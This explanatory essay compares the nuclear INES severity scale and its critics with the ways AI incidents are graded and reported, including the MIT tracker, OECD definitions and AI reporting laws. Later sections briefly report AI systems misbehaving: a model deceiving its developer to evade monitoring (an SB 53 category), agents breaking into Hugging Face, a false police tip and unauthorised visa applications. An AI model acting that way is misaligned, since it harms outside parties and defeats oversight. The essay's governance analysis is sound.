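The IAEA was less sure that a rating would help. Japan had not rated earlier leaks of contaminated water at the site, so the IAEA suggested preparing an explanation of why this one was different. It feared that a long series of low ratings throughout the clean-up would confuse the public, and proposed a communication plan to explain such leaks in general. It wrote that the highest priority was to deal with the leak and prevent others. A week after the NRA had raised the leak's rating by two levels in a day, the IAEA also warned that frequent rating changes would not make the situation clearer.

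Dalton (2013) reports in *IAEA Document Reveals Concerns Over Fukushima Communications* that the NRA posted the reply online. The IAEA had left it to the Japanese authorities to decide whether to withdraw the rating.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) eventually withdrew its rating of the H4 tank leak. In *INES Rating Not Applicable to Contaminated Water Leakage in H4 Tank Area* (2015), it gave the final rating as "Not applicable", reasoning that the plant was so badly damaged that incidents there were not necessarily comparable with those at other plants. This is a sensible objection to using a scale designed for comparison, but it applied just as well on the day of the leak. The public had already heard that the leak was at Level 1 and then at Level 3, and waited almost 18 months to learn that the NRA considered the scale inapplicable.

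## Whether INES measures severity well

INES may be the wrong tool for ordering an evacuation, but the IAEA created it to tell the public promptly, and in the same way in every country, how serious an event was. Critics, many of them writing after Fukushima, argue that it does this badly.

### The ceiling at Level 7

Because Level 7 has no upper limit, Chernobyl and Fukushima share a level although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much.

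The IAEA drafted an answer for officials who have to explain how the consequences of Level 7 accidents can differ so much. The answer is that the releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima were both far above the Level 7 threshold, and that the harm also depends on factors such as the wind. This explains why Chernobyl harmed more people than Fukushima, but not why the scale gives two such different releases the same rating.

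The IAEA could add levels in the same tenfold steps, with Level 8 starting at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be Level 9. Fukushima would be Level 7 by NISA's estimate and Level 8 by the Nuclear Safety Commission's. Officials would not have had to give Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl, but they would have had to choose between the two estimates, which both give Level 7 on the current scale.

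A fixed top level also makes a rating easier to explain. The IAEA suggests telling the public that an event is at Level 3 on a scale where 7 is the highest, which gives people a rough idea of its severity. The objection is correct, but so far it applies to only two accidents, and officials can address it by stating the size of the release alongside the level.

### One number for size and effects

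David Smythe, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, thinks INES's most serious fault is that it confuses magnitude with intensity, which seismologists keep separate. An earthquake has one magnitude, which describes its size at the source, but its intensity describes its effects on people in a particular place, so it varies by location.

INES combines the two. An accident can be rated Level 5 for a large release, for several deaths, as with the abandoned caesium source, or for melted fuel, as at Three Mile Island.

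Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale for quantification of severe and catastrophic events*, proposed a scale that measures only the release:

M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the amount released into the air beyond the site, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent, calculated with the IAEA's conversion factors. Multiplying by 20 aligns the new scale with INES. For example, a release of 500 TBq, the top of Level 4, gives 20 × 500 = 10,000, whose logarithm is 4.0. Each whole step up the scale means a release ten times larger. The scale allows decimals and has no upper limit.

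The article gives these values for the four largest accidents:

| Accident | Release (TBq) | Magnitude | INES level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 | 7 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 6 |

Smythe found usable release estimates for 33 accidents, 20 of them at Sellafield in Britain. Apart from the four in the table, none was above magnitude 5.2. He took the gap between those four and the rest as a sign that an accident approaching magnitude 5 is likely to run out of control, and he expected an accident of magnitude 7 or more every 12 to 15 years.

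Smythe's magnitude for Three Mile Island is hard to accept. In the IAEA's worked example of that kind of accident, the release was too small even for Level 4, which would put the magnitude below about 3. Smythe's figure implies a release tens of thousands of times larger. He defends it in *Nuclear accidents*, a plain-language summary, by arguing that a large magnitude need not mean great harm, as with a deep earthquake far from any town. He also argues that the US government and courts suppressed evidence of harm, and cites studies that found raised cancer rates near the plant. The first argument is true in general, but it doesn't show how much material escaped. The second would matter more if the studies were right, but cancer rates would still be an indirect way to estimate a release.

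Two of Smythe's other values are also high. His release for Fukushima is more than four times NISA's estimate. The IAEA's example of an exploding waste tank, which appears to describe Kyshtym, comes to about 20,500 TBq, or magnitude 5.6. Smythe thought it highly unlikely that the gap was an error in the data, because Kyshtym's magnitude would have to fall by 1.6, Fukushima's by 1.2 and Three Mile Island's by 1.0. The IAEA's figures lower Kyshtym's by 1.7 and Three Mile Island's by about 5. NISA's estimate lowers Fukushima's by only 0.6, so a smaller gap remains below it. The formula is objective, but its result is only as accurate as the release estimate, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

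### What a release scale leaves out

A magnitude based on the logarithm of the release can't be calculated for a near miss, because nothing is released and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse would have no magnitude, and neither would an event at a Nuclear Fuel Services fuel plant in the US, where an accidental chain reaction could have started but did not. The NRC reported that event as Level 2, and the plant closed for seven months, according to *Meltdown or Mishap?* (Biello 2008), an article in the IAEA's magazine.

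Smythe acknowledged that his scale covers only releases into the air and does not predict doses. He wanted to keep INES alongside it, rewritten as an intensity scale in Roman numerals for the dose at a particular place and time. This is the best part of the proposal, since residents care more about the danger where they live than about the total release. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has since developed a Radiation Hazard Scale for the immediate potential impact of a radiation emergency, which NTI's *Risky Business* compares to the familiar categories for hurricanes.

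It is less clear that the public needs decimals. Smythe argues that people are used to earthquake magnitudes and that his number would be more honest than an INES level. But instruments record an earthquake as it happens, whereas NISA took a month to publish an estimate of the Fukushima release, and Smythe's magnitude would have had to wait for that estimate. The magnitude would have been 6.9 by NISA's figure, 7.1 by the Nuclear Safety Commission's and 7.5 by Smythe's, and people might have mistaken each revision for a change at the plant. They could also miss that a rise from 7.5 to 8.0 means three times the release.

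A weaker form of Smythe's complaint about mixing is right. People cannot tell from a level alone whether an event killed someone, melted a core or only came close to an accident, so officials have to explain why the event received that level. The user's manual already asks them to report confirmed injuries, the number of people exposed and their doses, but it asks only for a general statement of whether there was a radioactive release. Smythe is right that they should also report the amount released.

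### Missing levels and the comparison with cost

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette make the broadest statistical criticism in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They collected 174 events at nuclear energy facilities, including mines and fuel factories, that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 in property damage. Only 72 of the events (41%) had an INES level. The share was 74% in Western Europe, 68% in Eastern Europe, 26% in Asia and 20% in North America.

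Coverage was better for the 15 most costly events, 13 of which had a level. The low American share may partly reflect the NRC's older, narrower rating policy. Many events also happened before the scale existed, so they have a level only if someone rated them later.

Wheatley and his co-authors then compared the levels with cost in 2013 dollars. Their measure included destroyed property, evacuation, clean-up, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. They fitted a line to the results:

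log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

According to this line, each level multiplies the cost by about 2.7, far less than the tenfold increase in severity that the scale's designers intended. A Level 7 accident should cost about $4.5 billion, but Fukushima's estimated cost was $166 billion, which would put it at Level 10.6 if the scale went that high. Costs at Levels 3 and 4 showed no statistically significant difference, although the IAEA calls Level 3 an incident and Level 4 an accident.

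These results show that INES is a poor guide to the cost of an accident, but as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, it is not designed to measure cost. Cost depends on nearby property, the size of the evacuation and how long the plant stays shut. A Level 3 near miss can be expensive because of the repairs that follow.

The comparison with releases is fairer, because Levels 4 to 7 have release criteria. In the paper's data, magnitude rose by about 1.7 for each INES level, when a perfect match would give 1. The paper concluded that the largest releases were rated too low and that some Level 3 events belonged at Level 2. However, its magnitudes come from Smythe, including the 7.9 for Three Mile Island, which is at Level 5 because its fuel melted. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from disputed estimates and from events that raters graded on criteria other than releases.

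In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a shorter paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) enlarged the dataset to 216 events, half of which had INES levels. They recommended replacing INES with continuous scales based on radiation, cost or both. But a continuous scale would still need a definition of severity, because radiation and cost can differ widely. In their earlier table, Three Mile Island and a July 1955 accident at Sellafield each cost just under $3 billion, but their magnitudes were 7.9 and −2.4, which would make the first release about 18 billion times the second.

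Later work by some of the same researchers is less critical of INES. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues gathered about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources, and used INES levels, official or assigned, as a rough measure of safety. A larger collection, *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, has 1,250 events and records each one's origin, contributing factors and severity of failures separately. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) uses a database of accident precursors to estimate the risks of operating plants. Researchers need this kind of detail to learn from near misses, and a single number can't provide it.

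### How far the IAEA's replies go

The IAEA never meant INES to be a complete record. According to the 2016 paper, French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for nuclear safety. Very few reach the INES database, largely because countries agree to share only the more serious or newsworthy events.

The IAEA also advises against using INES to compare the safety of countries or companies. Countries report minor events differently, raters find it hard to be consistent at the boundary between Levels 0 and 1, and higher-level events are too rare for meaningful statistics. The regional gaps in coverage support this advice. Counting ratings would have made Western Europe look unusually dangerous, partly because it rated more of its events.

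However, this reply doesn't justify rating similar events inconsistently. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?*, some specialists said the criteria were vague and open to each country's interpretation. The suggested release boundaries limit how freely raters can interpret the criteria for serious accidents, but raters have more freedom with minor events.

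The public record is also weaker than it should be. In 2014 the IAEA's public website showed subscribers only the past year's events, and national officers decided who could see the archive. Current entries are open but can be slow to appear. For example, the IAEA lists a Level 2 event of 17 February 2026 in which a radiographer at a French hospital was contaminated. The hospital told the regulator on 6 March, but the regulator's report to the IAEA site is dated 5 June, three months later. The IAEA aims for 24 hours for such events.

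### Raters with a stake in the result

Some operators publish graphs of their events by INES level, or count events at certain levels in performance-related schemes. The IAEA warns that the more they do this, the more pressure there may be to justify a lower rating.

Some countries have also required operators to report an event to the regulator only if it is rated Level 1 or above. An operator that rates its own event at Level 0 could then avoid both a bad rating and the report, and the regulator might never learn of the event or check its rating. The IAEA lists keeping reporting rules separate from INES levels as good practice.

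Smythe is suspicious of the IAEA, which he calls a trade association for nuclear power. It is an intergovernmental body, though its statute does commit it to expanding the contribution of atomic energy. That interest could influence the criteria, but national authorities assign the levels, and a high rating may embarrass both them and the operator.

There is little evidence that countries rate their own events too low. Wheatley and his co-authors noticed that INES levels fell by more than costs did after 1980, and suggested that raters might have underestimated recent events. But people who rated older events retrospectively, after INES was introduced in 1990, probably chose the notorious ones, which would produce the same pattern. Japan's regulator also gave the Fukushima accident the highest level. A better test would be to give independent raters the facts of a sample of events and compare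 their levels with the official ones.

The conflict of interest is the strongest objection, because none of the replies removes it. Calling INES a communication tool strengthens the objection, if anything, since a message about safety is worth little when the public distrusts the sender. Review by the regulator helps guard against biased ratings by operators, but regulators also have reputations to protect, and the IAEA discourages other countries from offering a second opinion.

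The IAEA could reduce the problem, without changing any criteria, by publishing countries' explanations of their ratings. When a country posts an event, its officer explains on a form how the level follows from the manual. Officers in other countries can read this explanation, but the public cannot. Publishing it would let outside experts check the reasoning.

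## How AI incidents are graded after the fact

INES covers events involving radiation or nuclear safety, and such events are usually easy to recognise. People who study AI still disagree about what an AI incident is, particularly about whether a near miss counts.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed five definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

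| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | A hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | The system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment |
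| Serious AI incident | Someone dies, or one of the other harms is serious; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope |

A single death makes an incident serious, but Perset and Aranda give no thresholds for the other harms and accept that countries may define seriousness differently. They count psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property. Several small incidents can together count as a serious one.

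Whether an event is a disaster depends partly on the people it affects. The same harm could be a disaster in a small town but only a serious incident in a large city with more hospitals and money. When INES raters rate a release by its size, the rating does not depend on the people affected.

The OECD classifies a near miss as a hazard, not an incident. But the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AIID's definition of an incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" lets editors add an event before anyone has proved what happened.

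Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. They reserve "hazard" for a dangerous condition in the system itself, such as a flaw that nobody has yet triggered. Anyone comparing incident counts from two sources therefore needs to check which definition each uses.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to records from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

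The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm. Ten are based on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): physical harm; financial loss; damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; malicious content; differential treatment; and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. They also needed their own severity levels, because CSET had left severity to a future version of its framework.

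A language model does the rating, in a system that the company Arcola AI built and runs. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version with two steps. The model first read all the reports of an incident, summarised them and identified the harms. It then rated each harm from a structured list, without the original reports, because their commentary had led to misclassifications. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision.

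Each kind of harm gets a level from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, published thresholds for the original ten kinds as part of a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The tracker's current wording may differ. Four of the ten look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
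|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
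| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or a global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide |

The levels are much wider than those of INES. Level 4 for physical harm covers about a hundred to a million deaths, a factor of 10,000, while an INES release level spans a factor of ten. The scale also leaves a gap between Levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

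### How far to trust the ratings

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, which is a low standard. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is usually labeled "fair". On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

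The reviewers then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Ratings from several of the eight language models in the pilot matched this consensus at least as well as the reviewers' original ratings had matched each other. But this comparison favours the models, because a consensus removes some of each reviewer's mistakes and so should be easier to match than one person's ratings. It would be fairer to compare both people and models with the consensus of a separate group.

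*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a different system with individual raters. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average agreement was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Each topic had at most six pairs of human raters, so the paper treats the result only as a sanity check. The two studies suggest that a model can be about as consistent at this task as people, who aren't very consistent themselves.

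In spot-checks of the tracker in 2025, Mylius found that the severity ratings of around 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still says on the tracker's front page that it has not completed a systematic validation study.

Some ratings are hard to believe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm. Ten incidents were rated Level 5 for direct financial harm, which by the thresholds above would mean that each cost at least $100 billion. Either the tracker uses other thresholds or the model rated some of these incidents far too high.

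### Grading the Moltbook exposure

Moltbook is an online platform for AI agents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in. The event is number 1364 in the AIID. The published thresholds would give the following result, though the tracker's model may have rated the event differently.

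1. **Does it count?** The AIID accepted it. Under the OECD's definitions it could be an incident, if the exposure violated people's privacy rights, or only a hazard, if nobody misused the data. A sceptic could also object that an exposed database is an ordinary security failure that has little to do with AI.
2. **Which harms occurred?** The researchers obtained personal data, which is a privacy harm. Gomez and colleagues mention no injuries, financial losses or other damage, so the other twelve kinds of harm are at Level 1.
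3. **How serious was the privacy harm?** The 35,000 addresses fall between 1,000 and 1 million people, which gives Level 3.
4. **Could another rater disagree?** A rater who considered email addresses "basic data", and the breach contained because researchers found it, could choose Level 1. A rater who counted each token as a person would choose Level 4, but that is probably wrong, since there were about 43 tokens for every email address.
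5. **What is the final rating?** Level 3 for privacy and Level 1 for everything else. The tracker does not combine them.

Gomez and colleagues rated the harm Level 2 or 3 and thought it could have reached Level 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the data. The tracker's levels for actual harm do not count that potential harm.

### The tracker and INES compared

| | MIT tracker | INES |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Thirteen separate ratings | One level, the highest from up to three areas |
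| Basis | Casualties, money or people affected for some harms, and verbal descriptions for others | Releases, doses and fuel damage, with more judgement for weakened defences |
| Who rates | A language model, using public reports | National authorities, often on the operator's proposal |
| A near miss that harms nobody | Level 1 | Up to Level 3 |

Rating each type of harm separately avoids the mixing that Smythe objected to in INES, because readers can see whether an incident injured people or exposed their data. But Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for different harms. A breach of 35,000 email addresses and a crash that kills 90 people can both be Level 3, so the levels can't rank incidents overall.

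Gomez and colleagues assessed sexualised images that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, without the consent of those depicted. At the peak, users generated about 6,700 an hour. The episode reached Level 3 for several kinds of harm but Level 4 for none, although regulators treated it as severe. An AI scale could raise an incident's rating by one level when several kinds of harm reach Level 3, much as INES raters do when many people exceed a dose criterion, but someone would have to justify that rule.

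Statistics can't settle how to combine the ratings either. Giudici and colleagues calculated a score that rises as ratings move towards the top levels, and environmental harm came last. It came first on an index of how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels. The index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461 because nearly every incident is rated negligible for it. Giudici and colleagues' warning that a high index value does not mean greater severity is a better guide than their suggestion that categories with high values may warrant closer examination.

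AI harms have no common unit like the iodine-131 equivalent, and some have no unit at all. Whether discrimination is "systemic" (Level 2) or "widespread" (Level 3) is largely a matter of opinion. Mylius found that the model and human raters disagreed more often about harms that the scale describes only in words.

The tracker is more independent than INES because neither the AI developer nor its regulator chooses the level. Readers can also see the model's reasons, whereas INES officers share theirs only with each other. Coverage is more complete too, since the model rates every incident it processes, while many nuclear events have no INES level. But a nuclear regulator can ask a plant for its records, whereas the model's ratings rely only on public reports. Wei and Heim note that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn safety lessons.

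The tracker's main weakness is how it rates near misses. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects them, but the tracker rates them as negligible if they harmed nobody. An older scale on the AIID has the opposite fault, because its "critical" level covers both incidents that killed many people and incidents that almost did. INES avoids both problems by rating near misses as high as Level 3 but always below accidents.

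### A list of safeguards

INES raters can grade a near miss because they know which safeguards a reactor is supposed to have. American plants must report some failed safeguards even when the failure did not come close to harming anyone. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had been out of operation for eight hours.

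Rating AI near misses this way would require an agreed list of safeguards whose failure counts even when nobody is hurt. Raters would also need to know what each safeguard protects against and what protection remains if it fails.

AI providers already have some safeguards that could go on the list. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated monitoring. Fast filters and classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, slower classifiers re-examine the exchanges the fast ones flag, and other monitors review the logs periodically.

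Suppose the fast classifiers failed for a week and nobody was harmed. On a scale modelled on INES, raters might place the failure at Level 1 or 2 if the remaining layers gave enough protection, and at Level 3 if they did not. But the slower classifiers receive only what the fast ones flag, so the same fault would disable both layers and leave only the log reviews. Raters of AI incidents would need a rule for such shared faults, as INES raters have.

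A reactor without working backup generators may come to no harm because the grid never fails. But a chatbot with millions of users probably gets requests for dangerous help every day, so if its safeguards failed, someone would usually make such a request before they were fixed. Raters would therefore have less reason to assume that luck had prevented harm after an AI safeguard failure, and more reason to search the logs for harm nobody had noticed.

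Providers alone should not write the list of reportable events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that each provider make claims about its system in a "national security case". These claims would affect which events the provider had to report. The paper acknowledges that this gives providers a reason to make as few claims as possible. A common list would remove that incentive, though the industry could still lobby to keep it short.

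With such a list, raters could grade the Moltbook exposure by the safeguard that was missing. That rating would be the same whether researchers or thieves had found the database first, and raters would add any actual harm separately.

### Proposals for a common scale

No government or international body appears to have adopted an INES-style scale for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the field did not yet have standard classification systems or a widely adopted way to monitor near misses.

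The closest official-style proposal, the American paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a "common hazard scale" modelled on the US government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

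This scale would grade AI models before any incident, according to how dangerous they are. It could not show how serious an incident was, but the required safeguards could serve as the list that a defence-in-depth rating needs.

Other proposals do grade incidents, but have little official support. Failure-First, a small project, has scored 38 incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems on five dimensions, for a maximum of 20. An attack by a Kargu-2 autonomous drone has the highest score, 17, while deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance software and injuries in Amazon's robot-paced warehouses both score 15. The index is a poor measure of harm because part of the drone's score comes from its autonomy and the absence of governance, so the same deaths would score lower under better regulation.

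Some projects aim only to standardise incident records. Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a severity field for each entry. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. Standardised records would make a common scale easier to build, since raters can't compare incidents if each report leaves out different facts.

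### Where one incident ends

Sidhu and colleagues list several questions that a common scale would have to answer, including how to treat near misses, when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

The severity can change depending on whether raters grade a single output or the whole pattern. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single Grok image might be at Level 2 or 3, and in one passage they put the whole pattern at Level 4 or 5. Elsewhere, they report that the pattern did not reach Level 4 for any kind of harm. INES raters can add up the releases from several reactors because the reactors share a site. An AI model has no such site, and thousands of companies may be using it at once.

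The tracker rates incidents individually, so it also misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. An AI scale may need a separate measure for such harm.

There is more agreement about the kinds of harm to record. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main reporting frameworks all cover physical, environmental and financial harm and try to quantify it. The frameworks differ over what else to include, such as how easy the damage is to repair. The number of people harmed may be unknown when the first report is due, so Sidhu and colleagues suggest making it optional or asking for it later. A provisional rating would also allow for information missing from the first report.

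Several classifications can coexist if they describe different things, such as an incident's cause and the harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting definitions a bigger problem, because a legal definition determines who must report an event, and some laws already set reporting deadlines for events that meet their definitions.

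## How AI rules decide when to act

Like nuclear emergency rules, AI rules name events and set time limits, but most of them only require a company to tell an authority what has happened. A document on NIST's website distinguishes incident reporting, which is formally notifying an authority within a set period after an incident, from incident response, which is containing the incident and recovering from it.

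A reporting deadline is the time a rule allows between discovering an event and telling an authority. An action trigger is a predefined condition that obliges someone to act or notify others when an event meets it. A reporting rule can also start a response, but only if the authority receiving the report already knows what to do with it.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have directly or indirectly caused one of the following:

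- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to a national authority once the provider has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

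The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. This is the closest thing to an action trigger in these laws, but the measures could come 22 days after the provider learned of the incident. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but moved during the year to postpone most of them until at least December 2027.

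For now, the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models matter more. They require providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of that. This sequence is more like a provisional INES rating followed by a final one than like an emergency declaration.

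California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
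- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

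Like an emergency declaration, the 24-hour rule concerns what may happen next. However, it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that someone has been harmed. Under this definition, a developer that discovers the theft of a dangerous model's weights does not have to report the theft alone, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

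When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

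New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it covers much the same incidents as California's law but requires companies to report them sooner, within 72 hours. Officials will still usually learn of an incident after the harm has occurred.

The table compares these limits with those for a US nuclear plant.

| Rule | Time allowed | When the time starts |
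|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 15 minutes to declare an emergency, then 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities | When signs that conditions have exceeded an emergency action level (EAL) are available to operators |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (largely postponed) | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider learns of the incident |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | When the provider learns that its model was involved |
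| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

Fifteen days is 1,440 times as long as fifteen minutes. Some of the difference is reasonable, because an AI company may need days to find out whether its model caused a harm that happened on somebody else's computers, and the authority receiving the report doesn't have to evacuate a town. A fifteen-day deadline is fine for learning from an incident but far too long if the authority is supposed to stop the incident while it is happening.

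### When the time starts

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 24-hour deadline starting at discovery would have left most of the delay, because the company did not know about the tip for about two months.

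A nuclear plant's 15-minute limit for declaring an emergency starts even if staff overlook an alarm. Under a similar AI rule, the time limit could start when a company's logs first contain evidence of an incident, which would give the company a reason to check them promptly. But control-room alarms are meant to get staff's attention, whereas a log may contain millions of routine entries. Regulators would first have to specify which signals a company must monitor.

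Some incidents may also have no developer able to notice them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models running on people's own computers could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices. A deadline for frontier developers does not help in such a case. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, which would at least give the people whose computers are affected a way to report the problem.

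### Washington demands immediate disclosure

In September 2026, the Trump administration's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models caused before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration took a firmer position on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted visa applications on a live government website.

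The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The task force called the process "not optional" but did not say how it would enforce this or what penalties companies would face. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

It also didn't define an incident or name an office that should receive the reports. "Immediately" is a shorter deadline than any in the table, but a company can't follow it reliably without knowing which events count. If it reported everything, officials would struggle to find the urgent cases, and if it reported only what it considered serious, it would be making a judgement that the government had not wanted companies to make.

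The task force started to fill this gap on 15 October, at its first formal meeting. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

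On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The task force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

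Legal risk is an obstacle to early reporting. Hoefer observes that an honest report may record what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbour arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Alternatively, the first message could be as short as a nuclear plant's, so that staff can warn others before they have to explain what went wrong.

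### The October guidance

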